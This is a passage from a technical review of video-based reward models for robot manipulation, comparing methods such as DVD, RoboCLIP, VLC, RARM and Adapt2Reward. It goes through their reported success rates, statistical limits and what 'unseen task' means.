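Even a few robot clips take work to get. According to Chen and colleagues' code page, the simulated demonstrations that come with the code were produced by a planner with a ground-truth reward, the kind of reward DVD is supposed to make unnecessary. A real arm has no such reward available, so a person would have to guide it or program its movements. Chen and colleagues also call the supplied demonstrations "very imperfect trajectories" and recommend hard-coding better ones. A discriminator that learns to match untidy robot attempts with clean human ones may accept attempts that don't properly complete the task.

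### The same discriminator with a different controller

An attempt under DVD's planner can fail because the discriminator picks the wrong video, the prediction model generates a video that doesn't match what happens, or none of the 100 sequences is good. Chane-Sane and colleagues partly separated these causes by keeping the discriminator and replacing the planner with ViP.

ViP starts from a library of recorded robot movements. In this test, DVD compares the human clip with the full video of each movement, and ViP averages the embeddings (the encoder's lists of numbers) of the best-matching 1%. A policy that has learned to reproduce a recorded movement from its embedding then acts on this average.

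The average success rate rose from 55.2% to 73.3%, and it reached 97.1% in the original scene. With a discriminator trained only on human clips, the average rose from 36.8% to 61.0%. Many of DVD's original failures therefore came from the planner and the prediction model, not the reward.

Chane-Sane and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that ViP compares the human clip with a complete movement, whereas DVD's planner compares it with a short part of one. A gripper halfway to the drawer could be about to close it, open it or knock over the cup. The second is that ViP compares recorded videos rather than generated ones. ViP is also faster because it has already computed the embeddings. It finishes an episode in under a second, while DVD's planner takes more than 16 seconds.

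These results vary more than DVD's, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points for the 73.3% average. That standard deviation comes from four training runs, so it includes variation between training runs, which is absent from DVD's repeated evaluations.

Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried using only the best match from the library, and success fell. They suspect that the comparison sometimes badly overrates the top match, and that averaging over many good matches reduces its effect. DVD's random choice among five high-scoring sequences may help for the same reason.

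### Limits of the method

One of the three limits Chen and colleagues name is that only the reward generalises. DVD may still recognise a closing drawer after the colours change, but the planner also needs a prediction model that can generate video of the new scene. The code includes a script for collecting random movements in each of the four scenes. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to make random movements there, to collect data for that model, before it could plan anything.

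Another limit of DVD is that it needs some robot demonstrations, as well as task labels for these and for all the human clips. LOReL, another method described in the Stanford post, gets its supervision more cheaply, from crowd workers who watched videos of a robot arm at a desk, including unsuccessful attempts, and wrote a sentence about what it did in each. A classifier then learned to take two images and a sentence and predict whether going from the first image to the second completes the instruction. The researchers made mismatched examples by shuffling the sentences among the videos. On a real arm, LOReL completed five tasks with a success rate of 66%. It still worked with some rewording of the instructions, but did not work well for tasks outside its training data, which contained no human video.

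The last limit is precision. Chen and colleagues tested DVD, in simulation and on a real arm, only on coarse movements such as closing a drawer or pushing a cup, which leave plenty of room for error. The encoder locates objects only coarsely, which would probably cause problems even on tasks that need much less precision than threading a needle or inserting a plug.

Yang and colleagues add an objection of their own, that DVD's training includes no failed attempts.

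### Same-task pairs for training policies

Researchers have since used same-task pairs to train robot policies without a reward. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced WATCH, a method that trains a world-action model, which predicts both the next movements and the video frames that would follow from them.

WATCH's first training stage uses only clips of people. The model receives a three-second clip of one person doing a task, the hand movements in that clip, and the current frame of another clip of the same task, usually by a different person in a different place. It then predicts the hand movements and frames in the rest of the second clip. Copying the look of the first clip would not help, because the room, camera and objects are different. The model has to find what the two clips share, much as DVD does with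 its mixed pairs. A second stage trains the model on robot demonstrations.

On a benchmark with a simulated humanoid, WATCH raised the average success rate from 40.9% to 68.3%. In room layouts absent from the robot's training data, the rate rose from 18.3% to 40.8%. The tests on a real humanoid had only ten trials per setting. After being given a human video of how to grasp an unfamiliar toy, the robot succeeded in four of ten trials with WATCH and in none without the first training stage.

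Most of the improvement came from how the pairs were chosen. Park and colleagues used task labels only to narrow down the candidates. They then ranked the candidates by how similar the hand movements were, using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one movement in time to match the other as closely as possible. When they paired clips of the same task at random, the success rate was 38.8%, slightly below the 40.9% without any training on paired clips. WATCH kept most of its gain when they mixed up half of the task labels.

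DVD draws its matching clips at random from those with the same label, the method that failed here. It can still suit a reward. WATCH has to predict how a hand will move, and a clip of someone doing the task another way contains little information about that. DVD only has to decide whether the task is the same, and a robot that nudges the drawer shut with its wrist should get credit even though no person would do it that way. Training on randomly matched clips teaches DVD this tolerance, but not how far a task has progressed, because every clip with the right label counts as a full match.

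Systems that take a human video as the instruction for a policy also differ in how closely they match the human and robot videos. In *Zero-WAM* (2026), the videos in a pair can differ in viewpoint, background and object position, so the model can't simply copy the person's motion. *Entangle* (2026) instead uses 21,269 closely matched pairs covering 635 tasks. The two videos in each pair have the same camera view and objects, and each reach, grasp and release happens at the same moment in both. Its rationale is that a policy learns each short burst of action from the matching moment in the human video, and that moment may show something else if the videos share only a task label.

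### Comparing clips to measure progress

A more recent reward also compares two clips, but without action labels. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Adapt2Reward's, trained a network to compare five-frame clips. Two clips match if they come from the same part of the same video. Clips from another part, from another video or played backwards count as mismatches. The backwards clips matter because a drawer opening in reverse looks like a drawer closing. The network can be trained on any video in which something changes over time, and no robot data are needed.

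To make a reward, RARM cuts one successful demonstration of the task into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1, according to its position. As the robot moves, the network compares the latest five frames with every clip and finds the best match. The reward is 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along than any earlier one, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the robot has reached 0.4 and its latest frames best match the clip at 0.5, it gets a reward if the match is strong enough. If the match is too weak, or if the robot drifts back to 0.3, the reward is 0 and its progress stays at 0.4.

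*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 reward models by what their output indicates. It places RARM among the models that estimate how far along a task is. DVD instead judges whether two clips show the same task. If it gives only one score for a whole clip, a robot gets little feedback from it during the task, whereas RARM can give a reward at any step.

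The team trained robots with RARM on nine simulated tasks, and it had the best overall success rates among the rewards they compared. They also tried using the strength of the best match directly as the reward, which is closer to what DVD does, but that version did worse. A robot can collect such a reward repeatedly by staying in a position that resembles some part of the demonstration, whereas RARM rewards a position only once.

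On a real two-armed robot, RARM's reward beat a success-only reward on three tasks, whether the robot had 30, 60 or 90 practice attempts. After 30 attempts, the robot picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials with RARM, compared with 9 with the success-only reward. It passed an object from one hand to the other in 14 trials with RARM and 5 without. In the simulated experiments, every method also received a signal from the simulator when the robot completed the task. The simulated results therefore show that comparing clips can speed up learning when something else already detects success. This is an easier job than DVD's, because DVD's planner had only the match score to guide it.

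## Similarity to a description or demonstration in a video model trained on people

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards a simulated robot according to how similar its rollout is to a sentence describing the task or a single video of it. It measures similarity with a video-language model that other researchers had trained on clips of people, and uses that model unchanged. The model's training data contained no robot manipulation. RoboCLIP doesn't need the fixed list of labelled actions that Concept2Robot requires, or the labelled clips of robots and people that DVD requires.

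### How RoboCLIP computes the reward

The model, S3D, learned from HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. One encoder turns a clip into a vector, and another turns text into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that a clip's vector has a larger dot product with the vector of its own text than with the vectors of other clips' text. Clips of the same activity should end up with similar vectors too, so a video can replace the sentence as the task description.

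Sontakke and colleagues hoped that the variety of people, cameras and rooms in HowTo100M would make these vectors depend on the activity and not on who performs it. If so, a video of a robot closing a drawer would get nearly the same vector as a video of a person closing one.

An attempt lasts 128 frames. S3D takes 32, so the system keeps about one frame in four, crops the frames and encodes them as a vector $z^v$. It encodes the sentence or demonstration as $z^d$. The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is

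$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v & t = T \end{cases}$$

The robot then learns by trial and error with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy receives the simulator's exact object positions as input, and only the reward comes from video.

Concept2Robot also gives one reward per attempt, but its policy makes only one decision per attempt, while a RoboCLIP policy chooses an action at every step. If the RoboCLIP robot closes the drawer halfway through an attempt and then moves aimlessly, it still gets a single reward for the whole attempt, so PPO needs many attempts to determine which actions raised the reward.

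### An open vocabulary without a scale

The main advantage over a class score is greater freedom in describing the task. Something-Something has no label for "robot pushing red button", but RoboCLIP can use that description directly. The wording still matters. For a door-closing task, Sontakke and colleagues wrote "robot closing black box", which describes how the simulated object looks.

They also turned a video of a robot pushing a button into a reward for closing a drawer, by subtracting the vector for "red button" from the video's vector and adding the one for "green drawer". Because the dot product is linear, the edited reward equals the rollout's similarity to the video, minus its similarity to "red button", plus its similarity to "green drawer". The resulting policy did better than one trained with a sentence alone.

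The drawback is that a dot product, unlike a class probability, has no upper limit and does not depend on competing descriptions. It grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Suppose, with invented two-number vectors, that the demonstration is (3, 4). A rollout with the same vector scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A rollout with the vector (9, 3) points in a noticeably different direction but scores 27 + 12 = 39.

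This happens in practice. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that RoboCLIP's reward differed by up to three orders of magnitude between successful demonstrations of the same task, which leaves no sensible cut-off for success. To use the reward at all, they rescaled it separately for each task. They scored many shorter pieces of three robot demonstrations and set the 5th percentile of the scores to 0 and the 95th to 1. Rescaling gives the learning algorithm numbers in a usable range, but it doesn't change which of two rollouts scores higher, except that scores beyond the same end of the range become equal.

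Another remedy is to go back to scoring descriptions against each other. *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (2024) describes a reward that uses a different video-language model, VideoCLIP, to compare the robot's video with detailed descriptions of the task and with descriptions of possible failures. The reward is high when the video matches the task descriptions better than the failure descriptions. The reward is computed over a short window that slides along the rollout, so the robot gets feedback during the attempt.

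### Does the similarity follow the task?

Before training any robot, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D's vectors were meaningful for robot video. They used Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, and collected ten videos per task, ranging from poor attempts to good ones. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the simulator's true reward and the video's similarity to each of several descriptions. The correlation was highest for the correct description.

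That would be good evidence, because a reward has to rank attempts at the same task, not just recognise the task. But according to its caption, the published chart shows plain similarities between videos and sentences. A high similarity to the right sentence shows only that the model recognises the task. Even if the chart shows correlations, ten videos per task give only a rough estimate of them.

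### What "zero-shot" means in the results

Sontakke and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). GAIL and AIRL both train a discriminator to distinguish the robot's states from demonstrated ones, and reward the robot for states that look demonstrated. Each received one demonstration, recorded as exact simulator states instead of video. These states are more precise than the information RoboCLIP's reward uses, but GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations, so limiting them to one favoured RoboCLIP.

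The main results are "zero-shot" rewards, meaning that the robot has already practised the task in the test environment with the similarity score as its reward, but has not yet had any further training on the true task reward. The true reward still had some influence, because Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the version of the policy with the highest true reward. They acknowledge that a real robot would need a person to monitor it instead.

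*RoboCLIP* tests sentences as task descriptions for closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button in Meta-World. On all three tasks, the method earned more than twice the zero-shot reward of GAIL and AIRL, and the paper reports that its policies could complete the tasks before any fine-tuning. The conference version plots reward per episode for these tests, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Meta-World's reward gives credit for partial progress, so twice the reward need not mean twice as many successes.

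RoboCLIP's experiments with robot demonstrations used the same simulated kitchen as Chane-Sane and colleagues. The kitchen looked little like S3D's training videos, so one video of the robot doing the task replaced the sentence describing it. Policies trained with RoboCLIP learned to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged one, while those trained with GAIL and AIRL mostly didn't touch the objects.

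The robot also copied the style of the demonstrations. In the video for the hinged cabinet, the demonstrating robot twirls its wrist. The trained policy also twirled the wrist, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The similarity score evidently depends on how the arm moves as well as on what happens to the cabinet. That could help a robot find a useful movement, but with a human demonstration it could also reward the robot for imitating gestures that are useless for its own body.

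Using more demonstrations made the results worse. Adding up a rollout's similarity to several videos is the same as comparing the rollout with the sum of the videos' vectors, and Sontakke and colleagues suggest that this sum may not correspond to any successful attempt.

### Human and animated demonstrations

The experiments closest to the original idea used demonstrations from outside the simulator. An animation of a hand pushing a red button served as the demonstration for Meta-World's button-pressing task, an animation of a hand opening a green drawer for the drawer-opening task, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge in the laboratory's kitchen for the door-opening task. RoboCLIP's zero-shot reward was again about two to three times that of GAIL and AIRL.

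Only one of the three clips shows a real person. The animations also have the same colours as the simulated objects, which could explain some of the similarity. The result would be more convincing with a control in which the robot was trained to open the door using the button clip as its demonstration. If that worked nearly as well, the reward would mostly be encouraging the robot to move its arm towards an object.

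Sontakke and colleagues say that with such videos or with sentences, the robot sometimes approached the object in harder tasks but didn't complete them. They then fine-tuned those policies on one robot demonstration that included the actions. In tests that included pushing a mug to a coffee machine and opening a faucet, this raised the reward by about 200% and turned partial successes into complete ones. These results show that the similarity reward is a useful starting point for a robot that then gets a proper demonstration, but not that a human clip is enough by itself.

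### How RoboCLIP did in other groups' tests

Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies with the rescaled RoboCLIP reward on four Meta-World tasks, including the coffee task, and got no meaningful success on any of them. The tasks were hard, since even the true reward gave peak success rates of only about 60% to 80%. But the learning algorithm started from a policy that imitated robot demonstrations, so the reward only had to improve that policy. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) ran the original code on three Meta-World tasks, with sentences as descriptions, and also reports low performance.

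The reward does better as a supplement to a task's own reward. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt RoboCLIP with a newer video-language model, ViCLIP, and added its score to Meta-World's task reward. Over ten tasks, the average success rate was 51%, compared with 44% for the same learning algorithm without the score. The effect varied widely between tasks, with success rising from 30% to 80% at unplugging a peg but falling from 60% to 20% at pushing an object back. With five training runs per task, some of this variation must be chance.

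Luo and colleagues' own method, which also uses ViCLIP, did worse than the plain task reward on a few tasks. They suggest this may be because ViCLIP was trained mostly on human activities. Testing this would require the same kind of reward from a model trained on robot video.

### A reward trained on many robots

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained such a reward, called VLC, on 698,000 captioned robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection recorded by many laboratories with different robots. This training used no videos of people, although VLC's image and text encoders started from CLIP, which was trained on internet images and text.

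VLC differs from RoboCLIP in more than its data. It produces a score after each sampled frame, based on everything seen so far, and its training loss penalises any drop in the score during a successful attempt:

$$L = L_{\text{contrast}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; S(v^i_{1:t}, c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1}, c^i)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the score, $v^i_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ frames of video $i$, $c^i$ is its caption, $N$ is the number of videos and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the usual contrastive loss, which raises the scores of matching videos and captions relative to mismatched ones. If the scores during one video are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the only penalty is for the drop of 0.1. Alakuijala and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 33, so the drop would add 3.3 to the loss for a single video.

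VLC also drops the comparison of two separate vectors. Instead, one transformer processes the caption and the frames together and outputs the score directly. In a test on 19 scenes from another benchmark, the model scored the one successful attempt above all the failed ones 60% of the time with separate vectors and 80% with joint processing. Adding the ranking penalty raised the latter figure to 88%. RoboCLIP's weakness may therefore come partly from its design, because a single vector computed without reference to the task can leave out the detail that separates success from failure.

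Alakuijala and colleagues always trained policies on the learned reward combined with a success signal from the simulator, and they gave the success signal 50 times the weight. The table shows the success rate at the point in training where Meta-World's hand-written reward solves the task. The rewards in the right-hand column were trained without videos of the six test tasks.

| Reward added to the success signal | Videos used to train it | 25 tasks | 6 unseen tasks |
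|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% | 41% |
| VLC | Open X-Embodiment | 63% | – |
| VLC | all 50 Meta-World tasks | 78% | – |
| VLC | 40 Meta-World tasks | – | 72% |
| LOReL | 40 Meta-World tasks | – | 59% |
| RoboCLIP | HowTo100M, then 40 Meta-World tasks | – | 50% |

The gain from Open X-Embodiment is 5 points, about the size of the standard errors, although robots learned roughly twice as fast on the tasks they solved both with and without VLC. Video from the simulator adds 20 points. Training on robots in general evidently can't replace training on video of the robot and surroundings used in the tasks. Some of the difficulty usually blamed on human video probably applies to any unfamiliar video.

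RoboCLIP's 50% came after fine-tuning on about 1,600 successful Meta-World videos, so it doesn't measure the effect of human pretraining alone. The result has a standard error of 12 points, so it isn't clearly better than using the success signal by itself. In a separate test without any learning, the models picked the one successful attempt out of six on unseen tasks. VLC was right 80% of the time and the fine-tuned RoboCLIP 46%, compared with 17% for guessing.

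These comparisons show that pretraining on people, even with some robot video added, doesn't make up for RoboCLIP's other weaknesses. They don't show how well human video would work with VLC's training method, a question Alakuijala and colleagues leave to future work. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a language-conditioned reward from a small set of robot demonstrations.

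### Choosing among recorded robot movements

ViP, the video-conditioned policy of Chane-Sane and colleagues, makes better use of human clips by relying less on the similarity score. It uses the score only to find the closest matches in a library of recorded robot movements, which need no task labels. For the scenes with the drawer, cup and faucet, the recordings came from moving the gripper through randomly chosen points.

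Chane-Sane and colleagues learned their similarity measure entirely from human video. They froze the same Something-Something encoder that Concept2Robot and DVD use and trained a small network on top with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of clips with the same label toward similar directions and pushes those of clips with different labels apart. They compare clips by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so a rollout can't score higher just by having a longer vector.

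ViP succeeded in 71.3% of attempts at DVD's three tasks, averaged over the four scenes. Using the encoder's vectors without the extra contrastive training gave 44.8%. With DVD's discriminator, which was also trained on robot clips of these tasks, ViP reached 73.3%, hardly better than with human clips alone. Human action labels were therefore nearly sufficient for choosing between recorded movements on these coarse tasks.

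Human and robot vectors were still not interchangeable. When Chane-Sane and colleagues skipped the library and gave the human clip's vector directly to the policy, success fell to 20.3%, slightly below the 22.8% for random movement. The vector of a person closing a drawer must lie far from those of robots closing drawers, but it is still closer to them than to the vectors of robots doing something else. ViP needs only this ordering. RoboCLIP relies on it too, but its robot keeps searching for new movements that raise the score, whereas ViP draws on a fixed set of real robot movements.

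In the simulated kitchen, the ordering worked better for some objects than for others. ViP opened the left door in 69% and 67% of attempts from the two camera positions, compared with about 22% when it picked a recorded movement at random. It opened the sliding door in 42% of attempts from either camera, compared with 30% at random.

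## How many tasks carry over from human labels to robots

Something-Something has 174 labels, and Shao and colleagues trained robots on 78 of them. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reused 68 of these simulated tasks. They dropped the other ten because the simulation didn't run properly or because the action in it had little to do with the instruction. They judged the 96 labels that Shao and colleagues hadn't used unsuitable, because they need two arms or involve actions that are hard to reproduce in the simulator, such as tearing paper.

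About 39% of the labels became usable robot tasks. That figure mostly reflects the limits of the robot and the simulator. For example, the classifier may recognise tearing well, but that can't be tested with a one-armed robot in a simulator without tearable paper.

The 68 labels also amount to fewer than 68 skills. Eight are pushes that differ in direction or ending, such as pushing a box onto a book or off it, and another five are pulls. A few have odd goals, such as pretending to throw a box or poking it too lightly to move it, and a robot that hardly does anything is already close to success on those. The folding task uses a book rather than a cloth, which makes it much easier than the label suggests.

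### Success on individual tasks

Shao and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot learned "a large percentage" of the 78 tasks, but the phrase doesn't specify which ones or how well. Success rates for individual tasks are more informative. Yang and colleagues give several indirectly. They changed the scene for six tasks and reported each new success rate with its difference from the rate in the original scene, so adding the difference back gives the original rate. The table combines these with the four rates that Singh and Liao quote from the original experiments, for the version with extra forces. All are percentages of successful attempts. Adapt2Reward is Yang and colleagues' own reward, which learns from human clips and from successful and failed robot attempts.

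| Task | Class score, original | Class score, 2024 | Adapt2Reward, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a book down | – | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a box away from a box | – | 97 | 97 |
| Moving a book up | – | 95 | 99 |
| Pushing a box from left to right | 95 | 91 | 86 |
| Pushing a box onto a book | – | 91 | 93 |
| Moving a box closer to a box | 88 | 90 | 87 |
| Pulling from left to right | 88 | – | – |
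| Putting something behind something | 51 | – | – |

With the class score, seven of the eight tasks reach 88% or above, and the eighth reaches about 50%. The two groups' results agree to within four percentage points on both tasks they share.

These eight tasks probably give too favorable a picture. Yang and colleagues used their six to measure how much a new camera angle or extra objects would reduce success, which is only worth measuring on tasks with a high success rate to begin with. They found that Adapt2Reward beat the class score on most of the 68 tasks, but on the six in the table the two rewards average 94% each. The class score's weaknesses must therefore be mainly on the other tasks.

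Yang and colleagues single out two such places: dropping a box onto a book and pushing a box off a book. These tasks, along with putting one object behind another, suggest that the class score works best when the object only has to move in some direction, and less well when it has to end up in a particular position relative to something else. Pushing a box onto a book, which reached 91%, is an exception.

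Adapt2Reward was trained on human clips for all the labels and, unlike the class score, also on 500 successful and 500 failed robot videos for each of 12 tasks. Its training included no robot videos of the remaining 56 tasks, but the videos for the first 12 showed the same robot, table and rendering style.

### Tasks that need only one straight motion

In a student study, *State of Video Understanding Models as Robot Task Verifiers*, Canberk objects that Concept2Robot's scenes are too easy. Canberk says the robot can succeed with "a single linear motion" in the scenes for pushing, grasping and opening a drawer.

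The original results are consistent with this objection. Policies that chose only a goal pose moved the gripper roughly straight to it, and they succeeded nearly as often as policies that could also bend the path.

The objection is more about the scenes than the reward, but it affects how much we can conclude from the number of tasks. If most straight paths through the box towards the right count as a success, the class score only has to guide the robot in roughly the right direction. A policy limited to simple movements also produces less varied videos, so it has far fewer chances than an unrestricted policy to produce one that the classifier badly overrates.

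In Canberk's alternative, which is still modest, the robot would move to one chosen position, then to another, then back to the first. That is enough to push an object, grasp one or open a drawer. Canberk expects the drawer to be the hardest of the three. The robot has to grasp the handle, which rarely happens by accident, and then pull it a distance that isn't obvious from the label.

Measuring how often a robot succeeds with random movements is a simple check on an easy scene. Chen and colleagues did this when they tested DVD, a same-task discriminator.

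### Three tasks without robot examples

In the changed-scene experiments described earlier, DVD was trained with robot clips of the test tasks. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed all human and robot clips of those tasks from the discriminator's training. The robot clips now showed the robot opening the drawer, moving an object from right to left, and leaving everything in place. They tested DVD on the same drawer, faucet and cup tasks, all in the original scene.

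They also varied the amount of human video. The smallest set covered the same three tasks as the robot clips, and larger sets added unrelated tasks. Each single-task figure is a percentage of 300 attempts.

| Training clips | Close drawer | Turn faucet right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 20.0 | 9.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 |
| Robot only | 67.3 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
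| Robot + 3 human tasks | 66.3 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Robot + 6 human tasks | 59.0 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Robot + 9 human tasks | 57.7 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Robot + 12 human tasks | 31.7 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 46.0 |

Random movement does fairly well because the tests are lenient. The drawer starts 0.07 units open and counts as closed below 0.05, so a firm bump is enough. The faucet handle only has to turn by 0.01.

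Success changes very unevenly across tasks, which the averages don't show. On the faucet task, it rises from 1% with robot clips alone to 53% when nine human tasks are added. With twelve human tasks, success at closing the drawer falls to 32%, less than half its initial rate.

The robot-only version probably closed the drawer so often without understanding the demonstration. Chen and colleagues suspect that it goes to the same part of the table whatever the human video shows, which would also explain why it almost never turns the faucet. It had learned from clips of the robot opening the drawer, and an arm that heads for an open drawer will often knock it shut. When they gave this version a robot video as the demonstration instead, drawer closing fell to 29% and faucet turning rose to 24%, so the content of the demonstration evidently mattered more once it looked like the training clips.

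On this reading, drawer closing later declined partly because the robot lost a behavior that had worked by luck. The version with nine human tasks is the most convincing because it has the highest average and also beats random movement by at least 22 points on every task.

It's much less clear that nine human tasks are better than twelve. With 300 attempts per task, luck alone can't explain a 26-point drop on the drawer task, but retraining the same discriminator might give a different result. The choice of human tasks may also matter. Chen and colleagues picked seven of their 15 candidates because they suited the simulated scene, and chose the other eight arbitrarily.

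An average can mislead even more than this. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy to copy the robot clips directly, given a video of the task. It averaged 15% across the three tasks, but it scored 45% on the faucet and at most 1% on the other two because it had learned to ignore the video and repeat one movement.

### Twenty trials on a real arm

Chen and colleagues then tested DVD on a WidowX200, a small physical robot arm. They trained DVD on 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks, closing something and pushing something from left to right, recorded in front of a file cabinet. For the test, they replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The robot had to close the kitchen door, a familiar task with a new object, and push a tissue box from right to left, a task that was not in DVD's training.

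Recording the random movements for the planner's video prediction model took about 75 hours in total, although nobody had to supervise the arm.

| Reward | Close door (familiar task) | Push box left (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Class score of the 174-way classifier | 4 of 20 | – |
| DVD, robot clips only | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| DVD, robot + 2 human tasks | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
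| DVD, robot + 6 human tasks | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| DVD, robot + 9 human tasks | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DVD, robot + 12 human tasks | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The class score did no better than random movement at closing the door, even though the classifier has a label for exactly this action. This is the only direct test here of the class score on a real robot.

Success rates from 20 trials are imprecise. Thirteen successes out of 20 is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. For the class score's four successes, the range is about 8% to 42%, so it could be useless or modestly better than random movement. If DVD with six human tasks were no better than random movement at closing the door, a gap as large as 13 successes to 5 would still occur about one time in 40. A gap as large as 13 to 9 would occur about one time in three between equally good rewards, so the table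 can't establish that six human tasks are better than nine.

The results are more reliable when pooled over both tasks. The three DVD versions with six or more human tasks succeeded in 66 of 120 trials (55%), compared with 10 of 40 for random movement and 11 of 40 for DVD with only robot clips. Human video clearly helped on this arm, but it remains unclear how much of it is best and whether the new task was any harder than the familiar one.

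### A second test with four tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the simulated experiment with their own planner and four target tasks: closing the drawer, moving the cup away from the camera, moving the faucet handle, and pushing the cup from left to right. None of the rewards was trained on robot clips of these tasks. The comparison included LIV, which scores single images against a written goal and was fine-tuned on the same successful clips that DVD was trained on.

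On average, random movement succeeded in 15% of attempts and the class-score reward in 34%. Success rates for the other rewards depended on how many human tasks their training included.

| Reward | Robot only | + 3 human tasks | + 6 human tasks | + 9 human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 19.0 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 40.1 |
| LIV | 27.6 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| Adapt2Reward | 29.9 | 44.7 | 69.3 | 67.0 |

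More human video helped all three rewards, and for Adapt2Reward the largest gain came from videos of tasks unrelated to either the robot clips or the tests. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding, and the result is stronger because it appeared in three quite different rewards.

The class score clearly lost to DVD in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but here it beats three of the four versions. Its performance seems to have changed less between the two comparisons than DVD's did. Chen and colleagues report that DVD beat the next best method by over 20 points on average across the four simulated scenes. Chane-Sane and colleagues list DVD's average there as 55%, so the class score probably reached no more than about 35%.

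DVD's position changed because its training data no longer included robot clips of the target tasks. The classifier's training data had never included such clips, and it still contained thousands of human clips of the target actions.

The planners also differ. Chen and colleagues planned each attempt in three pieces of 20 frames, while Yang and colleagues planned all 60 frames at once and always executed the best sequence. A complete attempt is closer to the classifier's training data than a third of one is.

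Yang and colleagues argue that whole attempts suit DVD better too, because it trains on whole videos. But Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained DVD on clips of 20 to 40 frames. That range includes a 20-frame plan but not a 60-frame one. Unless Yang and colleagues changed the clip length when they retrained DVD, their planner may have put it at a disadvantage.

The 34% success rate is an average over four tasks, so the class score may not have worked on all of them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it often led the robot to push the cup away regardless of which task they had asked for. For example, a success rate of 90% at moving the cup away and 15% at each of the other three tasks would average 34%.

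### What counts as an unseen task

Chen and colleagues say that DVD generalises to unseen tasks, and in the experiment with three target tasks they removed every clip of those tasks from the discriminator's training data. But DVD's frozen encoder came from the 174-way classifier and had already been trained on all of Something-Something with its labels, so it had learned to distinguish between opening and closing, and between moving towards the camera and moving away from it.

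Chen and colleagues apply a stricter standard to the competing method than to their own, DVD. Their table omits the class score on unseen tasks because the classifier was trained on all 174 labels, so none of those tasks is unseen. The same could be said of DVD's encoder. A similar question applies to Adapt2Reward, which starts from a video-language model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on Something-Something.

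A task can be new in at least three ways:

- There are no robot clips of it. All the unseen-task results above meet this condition.
- The part of the reward trained for the robot has no clips of it at all, from people or robots. DVD meets this condition as well.
- No part of the reward, including the encoder, has learned from labelled clips of it. None of these experiments meets this one.

Meeting the last condition would require training a new encoder without the labels for the target tasks and then training DVD on top of it. Even then, the tasks might not be very new. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022), which trains a different kind of reward on the same dataset, notes in its appendix that it is hard to find a manipulation task unrelated to any of the 174 templates. Labels such as "moving something up" and "pushing something from left to right"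 cover much of what an arm can do at a table. If the training clips show objects being pushed to the left, little besides the direction is new when a robot is asked to push one to the right.

The weakest of the three conditions is the useful one for many practical purposes. A reward that works without robot clips of a new task avoids the costly part of data collection, even if its encoder was trained on videos of thousands of people doing that task. The results don't support the idea that someone could film an action outside the 174 labels, such as buttoning a shirt, and get a working reward from it.

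### One word for every object

Although the target actions were familiar to the encoder, some of the combinations of action and object were not. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* counts the human clips that come closest to each of Chen and colleagues' tasks:

| Robot task | Clips with the closest action | Clips with the closest object | Clips with both |
|---|---|---|---|
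| Closing the drawer | 1,296 | 619 | 62 |
| Pushing the cup away | 937 | 951 | 4 |
| Turning the faucet right | 3,199 | 28 | 0 |

The labels use the word "something" instead of naming an object, so clips of different objects can share a label. A classifier can therefore learn what a mug moving away from the camera looks like from 937 clips, rather than only the four that show a mug. The faucet has no exact match among the human clips, but DVD still turned it in 53% of attempts with nine human tasks.

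The label leaves out which object matters, and Yang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the class score's weak results with the box and the book. The omission should matter little when the table holds only one loose object.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the objects in four of the Concept2Robot tasks. In the table, the success rate before each arrow is for the original object, calculated in the same way as earlier, and the rate after it is for the replacement.

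| Task and change of object | Class score | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing from left to right, box to cup | 91 → 88 | 86 → 99 |
| Moving up, book to box | 95 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
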